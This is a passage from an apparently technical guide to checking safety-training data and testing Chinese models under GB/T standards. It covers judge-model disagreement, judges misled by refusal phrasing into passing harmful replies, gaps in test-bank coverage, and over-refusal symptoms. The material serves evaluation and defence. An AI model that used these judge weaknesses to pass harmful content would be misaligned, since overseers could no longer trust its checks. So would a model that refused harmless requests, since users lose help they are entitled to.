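Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, kept disputes visible by labelling 37,660 Chinese responses as safe, unsafe or *disputed*, with 465 in the last group. Three judge models labelled each response first. People then checked a larger share of the responses on which the models disagreed more: 20% when all three agreed, 40% when they split two to one, and 80% when all three differed. A team working under GB/T 45674 still needs a reviewer for every safety item, but it could use a similar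 scheme to decide which items should get a second reviewer.

For a positive example, the safest policy is to treat "disputed" as a failure and rewrite the response until nobody disputes it. This is usually quicker than working out who was right. But a team that does this too often will end up with bland refusals, since hardly anybody disputes those.

### Automated checks

GB/T 45674 allows a mixed check, in which software examines the items first and people then sample its results. The simplest software searches for phrases, but in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A judge model did much better, and its labels agreed with a human annotator's at a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses.

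*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that two judge models agreed with three annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, although on only 80 examples. This is a reasonable argument for using judges on large datasets, which may otherwise go unchecked.

Two judges can agree on most responses and still disagree on many of the unsafe ones, because most responses are safe and easy to label. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges agreed on 90% of 400 responses to harmful requests. But of the 62 responses the first judge marked unsafe, the second marked 26 safe.

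Suppose the first judge was always right and the second one checks the 6,200 items, of which 186 are unsafe. The second judge would catch about 108 of the unsafe items, miss 78, and wrongly flag about 231 safe answers, for a total of about 339 flags. If the team counted every flag as a failure, it would void a batch that was only 3% unsafe. If people checked only the flagged items, they would never see the 78 that the judge missed. People should therefore confirm the flags and also sample the items that passed.

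Judges err in different directions. Kumar and colleagues found that nearly all of their judge's mistakes were unsafe responses that it had passed. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), by contrast, three annotators considered between 7% and 20% of the flagged responses safe, and disagreed with hardly any of the judge's passes. A team has to measure its own judge's errors on its own data, separately for safe and unsafe responses.

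Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), agreement among seven safety judges was low, with a kappa of about 0.23. Some judged whether the response complied with the request and others whether it fitted a list of harms, so they were partly measuring different things.

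Even with a single judge, the wording of its instructions strongly affects the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and had it assess the same responses with each version. The measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Among individual categories, the effect was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points, and harassment showed no effect. A team that changes its judge's instructions between two batches can't compare the batches' failure rates.

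### When refusal language misleads a judge

The most troubling fault is that judge models often rate a reply as safe when it refuses but also contains harmful content. Annotation rules treat such replies as unsafe.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced the fault to the data used to train judge models. They examined two widely used datasets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful", and in GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A judge trained on such data can do well by treating refusal language as proof of safety.

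The imbalance comes partly from how developers collect the responses. They often get the safe ones from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it, which usually don't. In WildGuardMix, the labelling probably also contributed, because GPT-4 was told to assess harm only when a response didn't refuse.

Feng and colleagues then compared nine judges' verdicts on harmful responses with and without refusal language. The judge trained on WildGuardMix was the most affected on that dataset's own test. Refusal language changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for up to 38% of the harmful responses, while unrelated sentences changed it for less than 1%. Versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had the same weakness, and smaller models were generally worse than larger ones in the same family.

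Two judges trained on a different collection, Aegis2, did far better. Refusal language changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the harmful responses, close to the rate for unrelated sentences. Aegis2's makers had added 5,200 safe responses that included explanations, offers of other help and changes of subject as well as plain refusals. This variety is a convincing explanation for the better results, although the judges differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the training data. Feng and colleagues also reduced the fault without retraining, by switching off a small share of each judge's internal components. Across seven judges, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary responses.

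Judges that compare two responses have a similar bias, which matters for preference pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models which of two responses was safer when the only difference was an apology. The correct answer was a tie, but most judges favoured the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the responses came from two different models, the apology had a smaller effect, of up to 15 percentage points. The order of the responses had a larger effect in that test, of up to 29 points, so a team should run each comparison in both orders.

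The judges in that study are old now, but its warning about validation still applies. Judges that agreed more closely with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to apologies, and larger models weren't reliably better than small ones. Panels of judges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

If a data team uses the same judge to check its data and the model trained on it, one error in the judge can affect both checks. A judge that relies on refusal language may approve a positive example that declines and then helps. The trained model learns to answer that way, and the same judge then passes the model. To avoid this, the team should include replies that both refuse and help when it validates a judge, have people read every long response that contains a refusal through to the end, and use different judges for the data and the model.

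### Testing the trained model

A clean batch doesn't guarantee a safe model, so GB/T 45654 has tests for the model itself. CSET's translation describes three banks of questions, which the developer should update at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Must cover | Assessor's minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of risk content |
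| Questions to refuse | 500 | 17 risks, on political and social content and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | China's system, beliefs, culture and history, as well as gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% rule is a requirement in the body of the standard. It applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass by putting a filter in front of an unsafe model. The pass marks for refusals are in an appendix of reference methods.

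With 300 questions, a model can pass while wrongly answering up to 15 from the first refusal bank and wrongly refusing up to 15 from the second. Chance has a fair amount of influence on the result at this sample size. A model that would refuse 93% of all such dangerous questions still passes about one time in ten, and a model that would refuse 96% fails about one time in seven. A developer whose result is close to the limit should run the whole bank.

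Coverage is a bigger problem. The bank of questions to refuse doesn't have to include commercial violations, so it may not contain any requests for pirated software. The first bank does cover them, but needs only 20 questions on intellectual property. If that bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these. A model could supply download links in all ten answers and lose only one of the ten percentage points it is allowed to lose. Developers should look at the results for each risk before the total.

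The wording of the questions may matter most. Yang and colleagues gave four Chinese models 538 plainly worded risky questions and statements, and between 0.93% and 3.35% of the responses were unsafe. On disguised versions, between 11.7% and 30.1% were unsafe. Yang and colleagues used a different safety policy from the standard's, so the results aren't exactly comparable. If they were, all four models would easily pass the 90% rule on the plain questions and fail it on the disguised ones. The standard doesn't specify what proportion of the questions in this bank should be disguised.

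Refusal rates aren't a reliable measure of safety either. Across all questions, Kimi-K2.5 used refusal phrases in 32% of its responses and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 12%, yet 28% of Kimi's responses were unsafe, compared with 24% of DeepSeek's. An assessor who counts only refusals could also mark a reply as safe when it declines and then helps.

Another gap is that the bank of questions not to refuse doesn't have to include harmless questions that only sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, so a model that needlessly refuses them could still pass. A team should add its own questions like these, in every language the model supports.

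Finally, the test questions must stay out of the training data. This needs care because GB/T 45654 suggests using a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. The simplest solution is to split the bank in two and use one half only for testing.

### Symptoms that point back to the examples

The way a model fails often suggests which examples to look at. The table is based on the experiments with refusals, preference pairs and harmful fine-tuning data described earlier.

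| What the model does | Likely fault in the data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Declines, then gives the dangerous content | Positive examples that open with a disclaimer and then comply, or recovery examples trained on the whole reply | The ends of long replies, and the settings for the loss |
| Refuses harmless questions that share a word with dangerous ones | Too few helpful answers to look-alikes, or the same opening in every refusal | The number of look-alikes and of different openings |
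| Fails on one risk or language and handles the rest well | One annotator's mistakes, or prompts lost during cleaning | Error rates and item counts for each risk, language and annotator |
| Gives vague but real help with harmful requests | Preference pairs in which both responses are unsafe | The safety label of every positive example |
| Refuses less often after DPO | Pairs of similar refusals, or safe responses used as negative examples | The share of pairs in each combination |
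| Recites one crisis message to everybody | A few templates spread over thousands of prompts | How often each response appears |
| Lectures users or cites laws that don't exist | Annotators who preferred moral advice, or reviewers who didn't check legal claims | The ranking rules and a sample of the reasons given |
| Replies with nonsense to dangerous requests | A "safe" label used as the only test for positive examples | Whether each response deals with the risk |
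| Behaves badly only in one format, such as code | Faulty functional data in that format | The functional batches, especially the most recent |

When a model shows a symptom, the new examples may not have caused it, so the team should first ask the same questions of the version from before the latest training. If that version failed in the same way, the new examples didn't cause the problem, but they didn't fix it either.

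If the fault is new, the team can search the data for the prompts most similar to the failed question and read the responses to them. The review and correction records show who wrote and approved each response, so the team can check the rest of those people's work. The most reliable test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the symptom disappears. With a few thousand safety items and a small model, retraining usually takes little enough compute to do before anybody rewrites a whole batch.
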